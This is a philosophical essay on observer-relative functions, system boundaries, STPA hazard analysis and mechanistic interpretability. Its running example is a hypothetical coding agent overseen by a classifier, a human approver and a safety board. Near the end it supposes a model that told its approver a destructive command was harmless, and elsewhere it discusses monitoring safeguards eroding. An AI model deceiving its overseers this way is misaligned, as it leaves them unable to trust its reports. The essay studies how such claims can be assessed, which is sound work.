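If functions are relative to a goal state, true claims about function are easy to find. A company can always say truthfully that its approver performs his function by choosing a suitable goal state, such as one in which somebody's name appears beside every command. A regulator therefore learns little from such a claim until she knows the goal state and why the company chose it. Garson recommends theories that restrict which activities of a whole system can count as its functions, for instance by appealing to past selection, current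 contributions to fitness or design. A safety case provides a cruder restriction because its top-level claim fixes the goal state, but this helps only if the company wrote that claim before it learned what the approver did well.

### When the goal state itself depends on attitudes

Weber limits his conclusion to goal states that do not depend on minds, such as an animal's capacity to survive. The coding agent's goal state does depend on minds, because deleting a database is unauthorised only if nobody with the right to approve it has done so, and in this setting rights and approvals exist only because people recognise them. No deletion would be unauthorised in a world without people, even though a disk might still fail. Specifying the goal state therefore does not remove the dependence on minds. For artefacts and institutions, this supports Searle's conclusion better than his examples about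 hearts do.

But the conclusion it supports is about how such facts exist, and it does not make them matters of opinion. The customer's administrator either approved the deletion on Tuesday or did not, and the records will usually show which. The company can be wrong about this, just as the shopkeeper can be wrong about the five-dollar bill. Weber's reply then applies much as before. Given what counts as authorisation, whether the approver reduces the number of unauthorised commands that run does not depend on what the company or the regulator thinks of him.

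### Four meanings of "observer-relative"

Part of the dispute comes from using one expression for four different properties. A function may be relational, meaning that a part has it only in relation to other things, including a goal state, but these need not involve minds. The moon causes the tides only in relation to the oceans, and Searle lists this among the facts that do not depend on observers.

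A person's interests may also determine which of many true function ascriptions they make. A map of a city's sewers reflects the interests of the people who maintain them, but the sewers would be in the same places without the map. Sometimes people's attitudes constitute the function itself, as with money, which would have no function without them.

A function ascription is arbitrary if no reason or fact favours it over its rivals. Searle writes that we can "arbitrarily" define biological functions relative to survival, as if dependence on our values already implied arbitrariness. Elsewhere he is more careful. He says that conventions are arbitrary, such as the chess king being larger than a pawn, but denies that rules, such as checkmate winning the game, are in general arbitrary in that sense, even though people made them. Physicians likewise have reasons to care more about the heart circulating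 blood than about its thumping.

Suppose the company writes in its safety case that the board's function is to stop unsafe releases. The board has this function only relative to some goal state of the company's release process. That isn't a problem as long as the company specifies the goal state. For example, the goal state might be that customers never receive a version of the agent for which at least 1% of the unauthorised destructive commands ran in tests.

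The regulator's interests help explain why the safety case describes the board as blocking unsafe versions and doesn't mention its other effects. The board also delays launches, reassures investors and gives the chief executive somebody to blame, and the company's press office may care mostly about reassuring investors. None of these interests affects whether unsafe versions would reach customers if the board didn't block them. But the safety case can still mislead by leaving out relevant facts. If board members lose their seats whenever investors become nervous, the regulator needs to know that too.

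The board's power to refuse a release consists in people's attitudes and lasts only as long as people in the company accept it. Whether they accept it is a matter of fact, and one can check whether managers obeyed the last refusal. But acceptance could disappear overnight without any change to the software, so the company needs evidence that it would survive a very expensive refusal. Acceptance also doesn't make the board competent. Miller describes a fully accredited surgeon who is widely believed to be the finest in the land but cannot operate successfully on anybody. Miller denies that this man is a surgeon, even though he has a surgeon's official powers. Similarly, a board could have a veto and an excellent reputation even if none of its members could recognise an unsafe release.

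The problem is worse if the board's attitudes also determine what "unsafe" means. Suppose a release counts as unsafe exactly when the board believes it is. Then, as long as the company obeys the board, the board stops every unsafe release, even if its members never read the test results, and no evidence could show otherwise. The company can avoid this by setting a safety threshold before the tests. People still have to choose the threshold, but they can later discover that the board approved a version that failed to meet it.

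The safety claim would be weakened most if the choice of goal were arbitrary. If there were no more reason to judge the board by whether it stops unsafe releases than by whether it reassures investors, the company could adopt whichever goal its board happened to achieve, and nobody could criticise the choice. Searle's argument does not show that the choice is arbitrary, because people can have good reasons for their values. There are good reasons to judge this board by whether it stops unsafe releases, since customers could lose their databases and the company wrote the safety case to show that this is unlikely.

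## Where to draw the boundary of the system

A part's function depends on where someone draws the system's boundary, as well as on the goal state. Only things inside a system can have functions in it. The boundary also affects the result of a removal test, because other things inside it may react to the missing part, while the tester treats everything outside as fixed. A part can therefore gain or lose a causal-role function when the boundary moves, even if the part and the goal state stay the same.

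### One classifier, four boundaries

If the system is the model alone, the coding agent's classifier belongs to the environment and has no function. An engineer explaining how the model plans a job would treat the classifier like a customer's firewall, as something outside the system that occasionally blocks a command.

If the system consists of the model, the classifier and the approver, the classifier has its familiar function of blocking destructive commands. Without it, 100 of every 1,000 unauthorised destructive commands would run instead of 5.

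If the system is the whole company, including its deployment policy and safety board, the answer depends on which of the company's capacities we want to explain. Suppose the policy permits a release only if fewer than 1% of unauthorised destructive commands run during tests. The classifier contributes to the company's capacity to release new versions, because with the approver alone 10% of those commands would run and the board would refuse the release. But the classifier contributes nothing to the company's capacity to keep failing versions from customers, since the board would refuse those versions anyway.

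If the system also includes the customers and their regulators, the classifier could even do harm. Let the goal state be that few customers permanently lose data. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unauthorised destructive command causes permanent data loss in 2% of cases when the customer keeps daily backups, and in 80% when the customer has no backups.

| | Commands that run, out of 1,000 | Permanent losses with backups | Permanent losses without backups |
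|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on | 5 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Classifier off | 100 | 2 | 80 |

If the customers are outside the boundary, their habits stay fixed, so the company compares two figures in the same column and finds that the classifier reduces losses by a factor of 20. But if the customers are inside the boundary and stop keeping backups when they hear that the agent has a classifier, losses are 4 with the classifier and 2 without it, so blocking commands works against the goal state. If a regulator made backups compulsory, losses would be 0.1 with the classifier and 2 without it, which would restore the classifier's function.

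These statements don't contradict each other, because they are about different systems. But a company that wanted its classifier to look good would have a motive to leave its customers out of the system. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several criteria that might settle where the boundary goes without relying on the company's choice.

### Strong interactions inside, weak ones across

Few systems have obvious edges. Engineering X's *Beyond the boundaries* quotes the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who said there is no definite line between a car's exhaust and your nose. But some connections are stronger than others, and one could draw the boundary where they are weakest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1969 described complex systems as nested hierarchies of "nearly decomposable" systems. In such a system, interactions are stronger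 within components than between them.

The table below gives invented weekly counts of interactions among the parts of the coding agent's arrangement and its customers. The model produces 1,000 commands, the classifier passes 990, and the approver sends 970 of those to customers' servers and returns the other 20 to the model.

| | Classifier | Approver | Board | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
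| Classifier | | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Approver | | | 1 | 970 |
| Board | | | | 0 |

A boundary around the model, classifier and approver has 2,010 interactions inside it and 1,271 across it, which is a weak separation. If we include the customers, 3,280 interactions are inside and only one is across, the approver's weekly report to the board. By this measure, the system includes the customers but not the board.

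That is a strange result for a safety analysis, because one refusal by the board can keep a dangerous version away from every customer. We could instead measure an interaction's strength by how much removing it would change the share of unauthorised commands that run, and the board would then count as strongly connected. But choosing this measure already assumes a goal state, and someone who cared about how quickly customers' jobs finish would measure strength differently.

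The criterion also supports more than one boundary. The model performs billions of arithmetical operations for every command it sends, so a boundary around the model alone fits the criterion well too. This is no objection to Simon, because his hierarchies are nested. Near-decomposability indicates which parts one can study separately without much error, but it does not determine which of the nested systems the company's safety claim should be about.

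### Changing the part and changing the whole

Many philosophers of mechanism would start from the phenomenon that needs explaining and include whatever is relevant to it. Craver's test of mutual manipulability is meant to identify what is relevant. As Piccinini sets it out in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, the test requires the thing to be part of the mechanism and changes to carry over in both directions between part and whole.

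The second clause is good at excluding background conditions. If the electricity fails, the screening of commands stops, but sending the company twice as many commands to screen makes no noticeable difference to the power station. By contrast, stopping the approver's rejections changes which commands run, and sending a batch of commands through the arrangement makes him start reading.

Baumgartner and Casini object that the philosopher James Woodward's standard theory of experiments requires changing a part and its whole separately, which nobody can do. Piccinini replies that Craver uses a different notion of intervention, designed for parts and wholes, and that scientists perform such experiments all the time. He compares them to pushing the milk jug in a cart full of groceries, where a single push moves both the jug and the cart.

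Piccinini's own version of the test mixes causation with constitution. The experimenter changes the input to the whole and looks for a change in the part, then changes the part and looks for a change in the whole's output, which the part affects through the other parts. A commenter on his post doubts that this avoids the problem. She points out that if we relax the definition of an ideal experiment so that it may change a whole together with its constituents, we have to know what the constituents are before we can tell whether the experiment was ideal.

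For the coding agent, Piccinini's version seems good enough. The company can run ordinary causal experiments, such as inserting a command at the input to see how the approver responds, or overriding his rejections to see what runs. But the company must first choose the input and the output. If the process starts with the model's command, the approver is between input and output, but the customer isn't. If it starts with the customer's decision to hire a coding agent and ends with her data safe or lost, her backups are also in between.

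Including slower processes widens the system further. If many commands get through this year, the board may tighten its threshold and the regulator may issue an order, and both changes will affect how many get through next year. The board and the regulator therefore pass the two-way test over a year, but not over an afternoon. The test's first clause doesn't help, because it requires us to know already that the regulator is part of the system. Mutual manipulability is better for sorting what is inside a system than for finding the system's boundary.

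### Statistical boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. If I stands for the inside, E for the outside and B for the blanket, then

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B).

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the inside gives us no more information about the outside. This criterion looks promising because statistical independence either holds or does not.

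The difficulty is that it holds between variables, and somebody has to choose those. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the blanket depends on the chosen model, and the coding agent can illustrate the point. Suppose that 80% of the destructive commands that reach the approver are plainly written, and he misses 5% of them. The other 20% are cryptic, and he misses 30% of those. His overall miss rate is

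0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.10,

as before. Let the inside be the model's internal state, the outside the approver's decision, and the proposed blanket the command that passes between them.

If the variable for the command records only whether it is destructive, it isn't a Markov blanket between the model and the approver. Someone who knows that a command is destructive, and then learns from the model's internal state that it is also cryptic, should raise her estimate of the chance that the approver misses it from 10% to 30%. If the variable records the full text, she already knows that the command is cryptic and the internal state adds nothing, so the variable is a blanket. Whether there is a statistical boundary between the model and the approver therefore depends on which of these two accurate descriptions of the command is used.

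Another problem is that every group of variables in a network has a Markov blanket, whether the group is the model, the screening arrangement or the whole company. We can work out which variables separate a group from everything else, but that doesn't explain why we should be interested in that group.

### Levels

If the world is already organised into levels, with each system made of smaller systems, the boundary may not need a criterion of its own, because the company could look for the level to which its classifier belongs. Dewhurst and Isaac argue in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* that anyone who thinks, as Craver does, that functions depend on an observer's perspective cannot use this approach.

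They argue that to describe a component, scientists have to decide which influences on it count as inputs and which of its activities count as outputs, and that this depends on the function the scientists ascribe to it. Craver and the philosopher William Bechtel also hold that causes operate only within a level. On their view, an apparent cause running from one level to another is an ordinary cause at one level combined with the relation of part to whole. So any two things that interact causally in the description must be at the same level. Ascribing a different function picks out different interactions and so may put the same things at different levels, which means that levels are perspectival if functions are.

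Dewhurst and Isaac argue that how we divide a grandfather clock into parts depends on what we think it is for. The gears, chains and weights might seem to be its parts whatever its purpose, but we could equally divide it into left and right halves, or into wood and metal. The gears seem the natural parts only because we have some idea of which properties are relevant, and different properties would be relevant if the clock were a doorstop.

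Their main example comes from neuroscience. In synaptic firing, one neuron passes a signal to another by releasing chemicals into the gap between them. The two neurons interact, so they are at the same level. In ephaptic coupling, the electromagnetic field of a group of neurons changes the firing of a single neuron. The field arises from the whole group's coordinated activity, so it is one level above the neurons in that group. But it acts on the single neuron, so that neuron is at the field's level. Suppose the group includes the neuron that receives the chemical signal, and the field acts on the neuron that sends it. The two neurons are then at the same level in synaptic firing but at different levels in ephaptic coupling.

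Researchers still dispute whether ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain, but there is some evidence that it does. Dewhurst and Isaac cite Chiang and colleagues, who in 2019 observed slow rhythmic activity spreading through hippocampal tissue after they had cut it to rule out synapses as the cause. A computer model based on the electric field explained the spread.

Something similar could happen at the company. The approver and the classifier together produce a weekly miss rate, which is a property of the screening as a whole. If the company shows the approver this rate and a low one makes him careless, a property of the whole is affecting one of its parts. The interacting parts are then the approver and the classifier in an analysis of how commands are screened, but the approver and the miss rate in an analysis of how he becomes careless.

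The argument depends heavily on the principle that causes stay within a level. Someone who rejects it can describe both brain mechanisms in a single hierarchy, with the neurons below and the field above, and say that a whole sometimes affects a part. Someone who thinks that natural selection gives neurons the function of synaptic firing can reject the argument's first step. Dewhurst and Isaac also give no reason to doubt that the neurons, the field and their interactions are real regardless of anyone's perspective. But the argument makes it harder for a company to defend a boundary by saying that it simply followed the levels it found.

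### Agents and reference frames

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, face the same problem when they ask which systems are agents. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They start from a common definition, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we can judge each of these four conditions only after making some further commitment, and they call the four commitments together a frame.

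The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. A similar choice arises in Jiang's work on programs that use a neural network to process what they observe. We can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and the choice affects important quantities and which behaviour is optimal. Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables we put into our causal model.

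Goals are harder still. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since no action then does better than another. So we need a principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. Adaptation raises the same problem. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

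The argument is partly persuasive. Anyone who says that the coding agent is or is not an agent should specify whether they mean the model alone, whose rule stays fixed between updates, or the model together with a file of notes that it rewrites after every job. But Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, and their examples show only that there is usually more than one to choose from. They treat it as an open question which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and mention predictive usefulness as a candidate. If one of these principles is defensible, the choice isn't arbitrary, just as it isn't arbitrary to measure a train's speed relative to the track when enforcing a speed limit.

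The argument also does not show that every judgment about agency changes with the frame. There may be no sensible frame in which a rock rolling downhill is an agent. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally defined a frame or proved their main claim. Their conclusion does not automatically apply to functions either, since a heart or a classifier can have a function without being an agent.

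### Starting from the losses

Safety engineers have to draw boundaries whether or not philosophers agree on a criterion. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed to find hazards in advance. She treats safety as a problem of control because accidents can happen even when no component has failed.

In the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the analyst begins with losses, which are outcomes that some stakeholder finds unacceptable. She then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst environmental conditions. Next, she draws the control structure, which shows who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback. Finally, she works out how each control action could become unsafe and why that might happen.

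For the coding agent, the loss might be the permanent loss of a customer's data, and the hazard might be that unauthorised destructive commands can run on her server. One control action is the approver rejecting a command. This is unsafe if he doesn't reject it when he should, or rejects it after it has run. He might be late because he is slow, or because the software shows him commands in the wrong order.

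Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", which means that the analyst chooses its boundary. They say the most useful boundary for engineering includes whatever the designers can at least partly control. The designers of a nuclear power plant can control the release of radioactive material but not the wind, so the wind is outside the system even though it may determine who dies. An STPA glossary from the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, calls the boundary "an arbitrary construct". That is too strong, because the designers' control is a reason for putting the boundary in one place rather than another.

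Leveson's example of an automatic door, in *Engineering a Safer World*, shows why the analysis has to start with the system that contains the component. The obvious hazard of the door alone is that it could close on somebody. In a building, staying shut during a fire is also a hazard, so the door should open on request. On a moving train, opening on request is dangerous. Studying the door alone would not reveal these differences, and Leveson concludes that safety is a property of systems, not components.

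The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly claim that AI safety is not a property of a model. In the coding agent example, the model produces the same 1,000 unauthorised destructive commands in every arrangement, but 5, 50, 100 or all 1,000 of them run, depending on which barriers are working. A test of the model alone cannot distinguish these cases. The model still matters, because one that produced only ten such commands would be less dangerous in all four arrangements.

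Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to a coding agent that a leading AI developer uses on its own code. They reconstruct a generic developer from public documents, so their results are hazards to check for, not findings about any real company. They draw the boundary around the developer's organisation. The three controllers inside it are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent, which together control the company's code.

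A shutdown order from the safety team is an unsafe control action if it comes after the agent has done harm. The order may be late because the decision procedure is slow or because a warning sat in a queue. Nothing has broken in either case, and testing the model would not reveal the problem.

A second method in the same paper shows how a boundary can depend on the length of time under study. To analyse a single coding task, Carlucci and colleagues treat the developer's policies and permissions as stable background. Over weeks and months, the same policies can become a source of danger. The researchers suggest that exceptions accumulate and monitoring rules disappear, which weakens several safeguards at once.

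### Whose losses?

STPA depends heavily on the list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues list six, all of them losses to the developer: its intellectual property, the integrity of its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue or shareholder value, its legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure or code. They leave out deaths and the loss of human control over critical infrastructure because they assign those losses to society, a stakeholder at a higher level. They concede that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful in practice.

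*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) allows losses as severe as economic collapse and human extinction. The difference reflects a choice that the method leaves open, and probably not a split between rival schools, since Fillingham is an author of both papers. Carlucci and colleagues describe identifying losses and drawing boundaries as "interpretive acts", and expect that other analysts would produce different control structures from the same sources.

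Once somebody has chosen the losses, much of the boundary becomes a matter of fact that doesn't depend on the company's opinion. If the loss is that customers permanently lose data, their backups can prevent it, so a system without the backups is missing something relevant. If the loss is that any unauthorised destructive command runs, backups make no difference and can stay outside.

Some choice remains even then, because causes can be traced back indefinitely. The approver's school and the factory that made his computer both contributed something. Leveson and Thomas use control to decide where to stop, but different parties control different things. The company can only advise its customers to keep backups, whereas a regulator may be able to require them to. The company and the regulator could therefore agree completely about the loss and still have good reasons to draw different boundaries.

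So if we start from losses, most of the choice of boundary becomes a choice of which losses to include. Leveson accepts this in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she says that there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree it is important to avoid. The choice is still not arbitrary, because people can give reasons for including a loss, such as that it would be severe or that those who would suffer it never agreed to the risk. The developer also doesn't always get to choose. For example, Leveson mentions that the US Department of Defense specifies four hazards that every producer of nuclear weapons has to consider.

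The reason for choosing a boundary also limits what one can conclude from the analysis. A developer may have a good reason to analyse only its own losses, such as that its managers can act on them, but that reason cannot support a claim that the public is safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which discusses the use of Leveson's approach for AI, warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the greater the risk that people will treat passing it as proof that the system is safe. For example, a company could analyse every internal control action and never learn that its customers had stopped keeping backups.

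## Functions of parts inside a trained model

A trained neural network is harder to divide into parts than a body is to divide into organs, because it consists of millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted. Anyone who wants to say what a part of the network does usually has to find the part as well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks produce their outputs, assign functions to parts of several sizes. A neuron is a unit whose output on a given input is a single number, called its activation. An attention head is a component of a language model that carries information from one position in a text to another. A circuit is a group of such parts, with the connections between them, that reproduces some behaviour of the whole network.

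### Swapping activations

Suppose a language model has to finish a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The right answer is "Juana". A researcher might guess that the model works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. The first step would produce a variable with two possible values, and she would hypothesize that some part of the network carries it.

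To test this, she runs the model on another text, in which Tom and Ann find a pear and Tom gives it to somebody. She records the suspected part's activations and inserts them into the run on the mango text, leaving the rest of the network alone. Tom is named first in the pear text, so the part should now carry the value "first", and the model should answer "Kristi". If it answers "Ann", the part carries a name and not an order. If it still answers "Juana", the swap made no difference. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It tests what the part contributes, while removing the part would show only that the output depends on it.

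Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, generalise this idea. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and τ a map from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. Let i be a change to the network and ω(i) the corresponding change to the algorithm. In its most general form, H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every permitted change,

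τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

A network rarely matches the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is about 50% on a task with two equally common answers.

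Researchers need the map because a variable rarely has its own neuron. They recombine a layer's activations into new coordinates, make the swap in some of those, and convert the result back. The simplest maps are linear, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in any group of neurons, but they found it after rotating the activations. In Weber's formula for functions, the map identifies X, the part.

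### Rocks and walls

Philosophers already knew that implementation becomes too easy if the map from physical states to program states can be chosen too freely. *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out a simple account on which an object runs a program if we can label its physical states with the program's states so that the object passes through those states in the right order. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir recounts Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument that every physical system meeting minimal conditions implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed list of states.

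A rock slowly warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we label its states in the first and third minutes ON and those in the second and fourth OFF, the rock goes through ON, OFF, ON, OFF, just like a machine that alternates between ON and OFF. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

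The standard reply to Putnam's argument is that the labels given to the rock's states cover only what the rock happened to do. If the machine has a reset button, it would have gone to OFF if someone had pressed it, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Implementation needs the right counterfactuals, or truths about what would have happened in other circumstances. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) holds that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His account divides the system into parts and requires the causal relations among them to mirror the program's rules. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that, over a finite period, every open system still implements the sequence of states that a program actually goes through. This much weaker result is of little use to someone who can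 run a network on new inputs.

White's *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* quotes Searle's concession that a stricter definition might exclude the wall. Searle thought the deeper problem was that somebody has to treat voltages as 0s and 1s. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, agrees that this labelling is arbitrary, since engineers could have swapped the two digits without any loss, but he adds that whether they made such an assignment is a matter of historical fact. In a trained network, that history settles only some of the labels. The engineers decided which output stands for "Juana", but they did not assign meanings to the activations in between, so a researcher who wants to label those has no past assignment to consult.

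### A theorem about networks

Interchange interventions seem to meet the demand for counterfactuals, because researchers actually make the changes and see what happens. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this does not remove the problem. Their theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are, so one could put them in a list, even an infinite one.
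2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under these conditions, some map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network for all swaps that use values some input could produce. The map must be reversible but can be arbitrarily complicated.

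The result holds because the map itself carries out the algorithm. Since no layer loses information, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, compute the value of each of the algorithm's variables, and store those values in separate coordinates. When a researcher changes one of these values, the reverse map only has to return a pattern of activations that leads to the predicted output, and the third condition guarantees that such a pattern exists.

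The theorem is narrower than Searle's claim about his wall. It covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so it doesn't imply that a spam filter also implements a word processor. But interpretability researchers mostly know what a network's outputs are. They want to know which of several possible algorithms produces them, and an unrestricted map doesn't settle that.

A map that exists may still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They compared groups of neurons left unchanged, linear maps, and flexible maps that were small reversible neural networks. They trained the maps to make the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions, then measured accuracy on held-out swaps. One task was to judge whether two pairs of items are alike. The other was the task with names, for which they used Pythia language models with 31 million to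 410 million parameters.

| Algorithm | Network | Map | Interchange-intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair, then compare the results | Trained | Linear | Falls substantially in the third layer |
| The same | Trained | Flexible | Nearly perfect in all three layers |
| The same | Untrained | Flexible | Over 80% |
| Copy the first item, then work out the answer | Trained | Any of the three | About 50% |
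| Find whether the giver was named first or second | Untrained language models | Flexible | 100% |

The untrained networks provide the strongest evidence. Their weights are random and they can't do the tasks, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. The success must come from the map, which the researchers had trained to produce the right answers. The results for the copying algorithm show that a map can also be hard to find, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map was too small for that algorithm.

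Another result suggests a remedy. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on texts with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on texts with different names.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the trouble disappears with simple maps. They used networks small enough to search through the possible explanations one by one. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is on.

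The researchers searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they tried the network's possible sub-networks and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took only two candidates and looked for groups of neurons in which every swap had the predicted effect. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

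An invented network shows how two algorithms can both pass. Its inputs a and b are 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has three neurons:

P = max(0, a − b), Q = max(0, b − a), R = max(0, a + b − 1).

The second has two, U = P + Q + R and V = R. Its output is U − V, and a value above one half counts as "yes".

| a | b | P | Q | R | U | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
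| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher says the network checks for "a without b" and for "b without a", and outputs 1 if it finds either. She locates the results of these two checks in P and Q. If she inserts the value of P from the third row into a run on the first, the output changes from 0 to 1, as she predicted. All her other swaps will match her predictions too, because the output is (P + Q + R) − R, which equals P + Q.

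Her colleague says the network checks for "at least one" and for "both", and answers "yes" if it finds the first without the second. He locates these variables in U and V. If he inserts V from the last row into a run on the third row, the output falls from 1 to 0, as he predicted. His other swaps will also succeed, because U − V is above one half only when U is 1 and V is 0. Both researchers can report 100% accuracy.

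Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different places. These two are incompatible by that standard, but both fit into a longer description in which the network computes P, Q and R and then uses them to compute U and V. Some of the thousands of explanations in the experiment may also be parts of a longer description. Others are harder to combine because they assign different gates to the same neuron. If a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many inputs are on, it may be described as detecting "at least one" in one explanation and "both" in another. Perhaps the right description is that the neuron counts the inputs that are on, but the search couldn't find this because it allowed only variables with two values.

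As Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, but not to one. These were toy networks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

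### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers, because each map would in principle let somebody control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that not every true claim of this kind explains much. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, and they want to know what it will do on untried inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues add that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the maps, but this was true only of the copying algorithm. For the other algorithms, flexible maps reached high accuracy even on untrained networks.

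One restriction is to allow only linear maps, because network layers rely heavily on weighted sums of activations and later layers can easily use information in linear form. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model carries a causal variable in non-linear form. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do, however, so the assumption of linearity can be false for a particular network. The restriction also doesn't exclude every suspicious result. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task itself.

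Simplicity is a weaker guide. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss a different explanation just because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that networks tend to learn compact solutions. If that holds for the network being studied, a simple algorithm is more likely to be the one it uses. Without such evidence, a preference for simplicity is the analyst's own and does not help show which algorithm the network uses.

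The best restriction is to require the map to work on new inputs. Once researchers have fixed a map, whether it correctly predicts the results of swaps with unfamiliar names depends on the network, not on anyone's preferences. Geiger and colleagues cite work that used linear maps to locate the variables models rely on when judging whether a price lies between two others. The maps helped predict how the models would perform on variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira. Someone still has to decide which new inputs matter, but when a safety claim specifies a setting, that setting largely determines the choice.

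The analyst chooses which kinds of map to consider, but whether a given map succeeds depends on the network. Her choice is not arbitrary if she can show that maps of that kind predict behaviour that other kinds miss. If she chose linear maps only because they are easy to fit, and never tested them on anything new, the function she reports may reflect little more than her method.

### Whether computation depends on a perspective

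Some philosophers would say that a network computes something only relative to an explanatory perspective, a view called computational perspectivalism. Coelho Mollo attributes versions of it to Dewhurst and Schweizer, and argues in *Against Computational Perspectivalism* that it faces a dilemma.

He distinguishes thin perspectives, which reflect little more than one person's interests, from thick ones, which include a science's methods, theories and standards. From a thin perspective, a lamp computes the identity function because its output copies its input. A thick perspective excludes the lamp, since describing it as a computer doesn't help anyone predict or control it. Interpretability researchers who insist on simple maps and new inputs have a fairly thick perspective.

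But Coelho Mollo argues that if a thick perspective helps us discover facts that were there anyway, perspectivalism is no longer a distinctive view. It becomes either the view that computation is a kind of causal structure or the view he prefers, that some systems objectively have the function of computing. If there are no such facts, the perspectivalist has to explain why talk of computation is so useful, and the obvious explanation is that it describes something real.

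This argument helps in choosing between maps. If a linear map predicts what a model does with new names and a flexible map does not, a plausible explanation is that the model represents the variable in linear form. But two maps may predict equally well, so the argument doesn't show that only one map is correct.

Coelho Mollo's own view requires more than prediction. He wants to distinguish a system that computes something incorrectly from one that correctly computes something else, which requires a standard for what the system is supposed to compute. The builders' intentions can provide this standard for the coding agent's classifier as a whole. But the builders had no intentions about its individual neurons, so a neuron's standard would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from training.

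### What a claim about deception needs

Suppose the company that runs the coding agent studies a feature of its model, a direction in activation space. The feature is strongly active in cases where the model told the approver that a destructive command was harmless. The company writes in its safety case that this feature detects deception.

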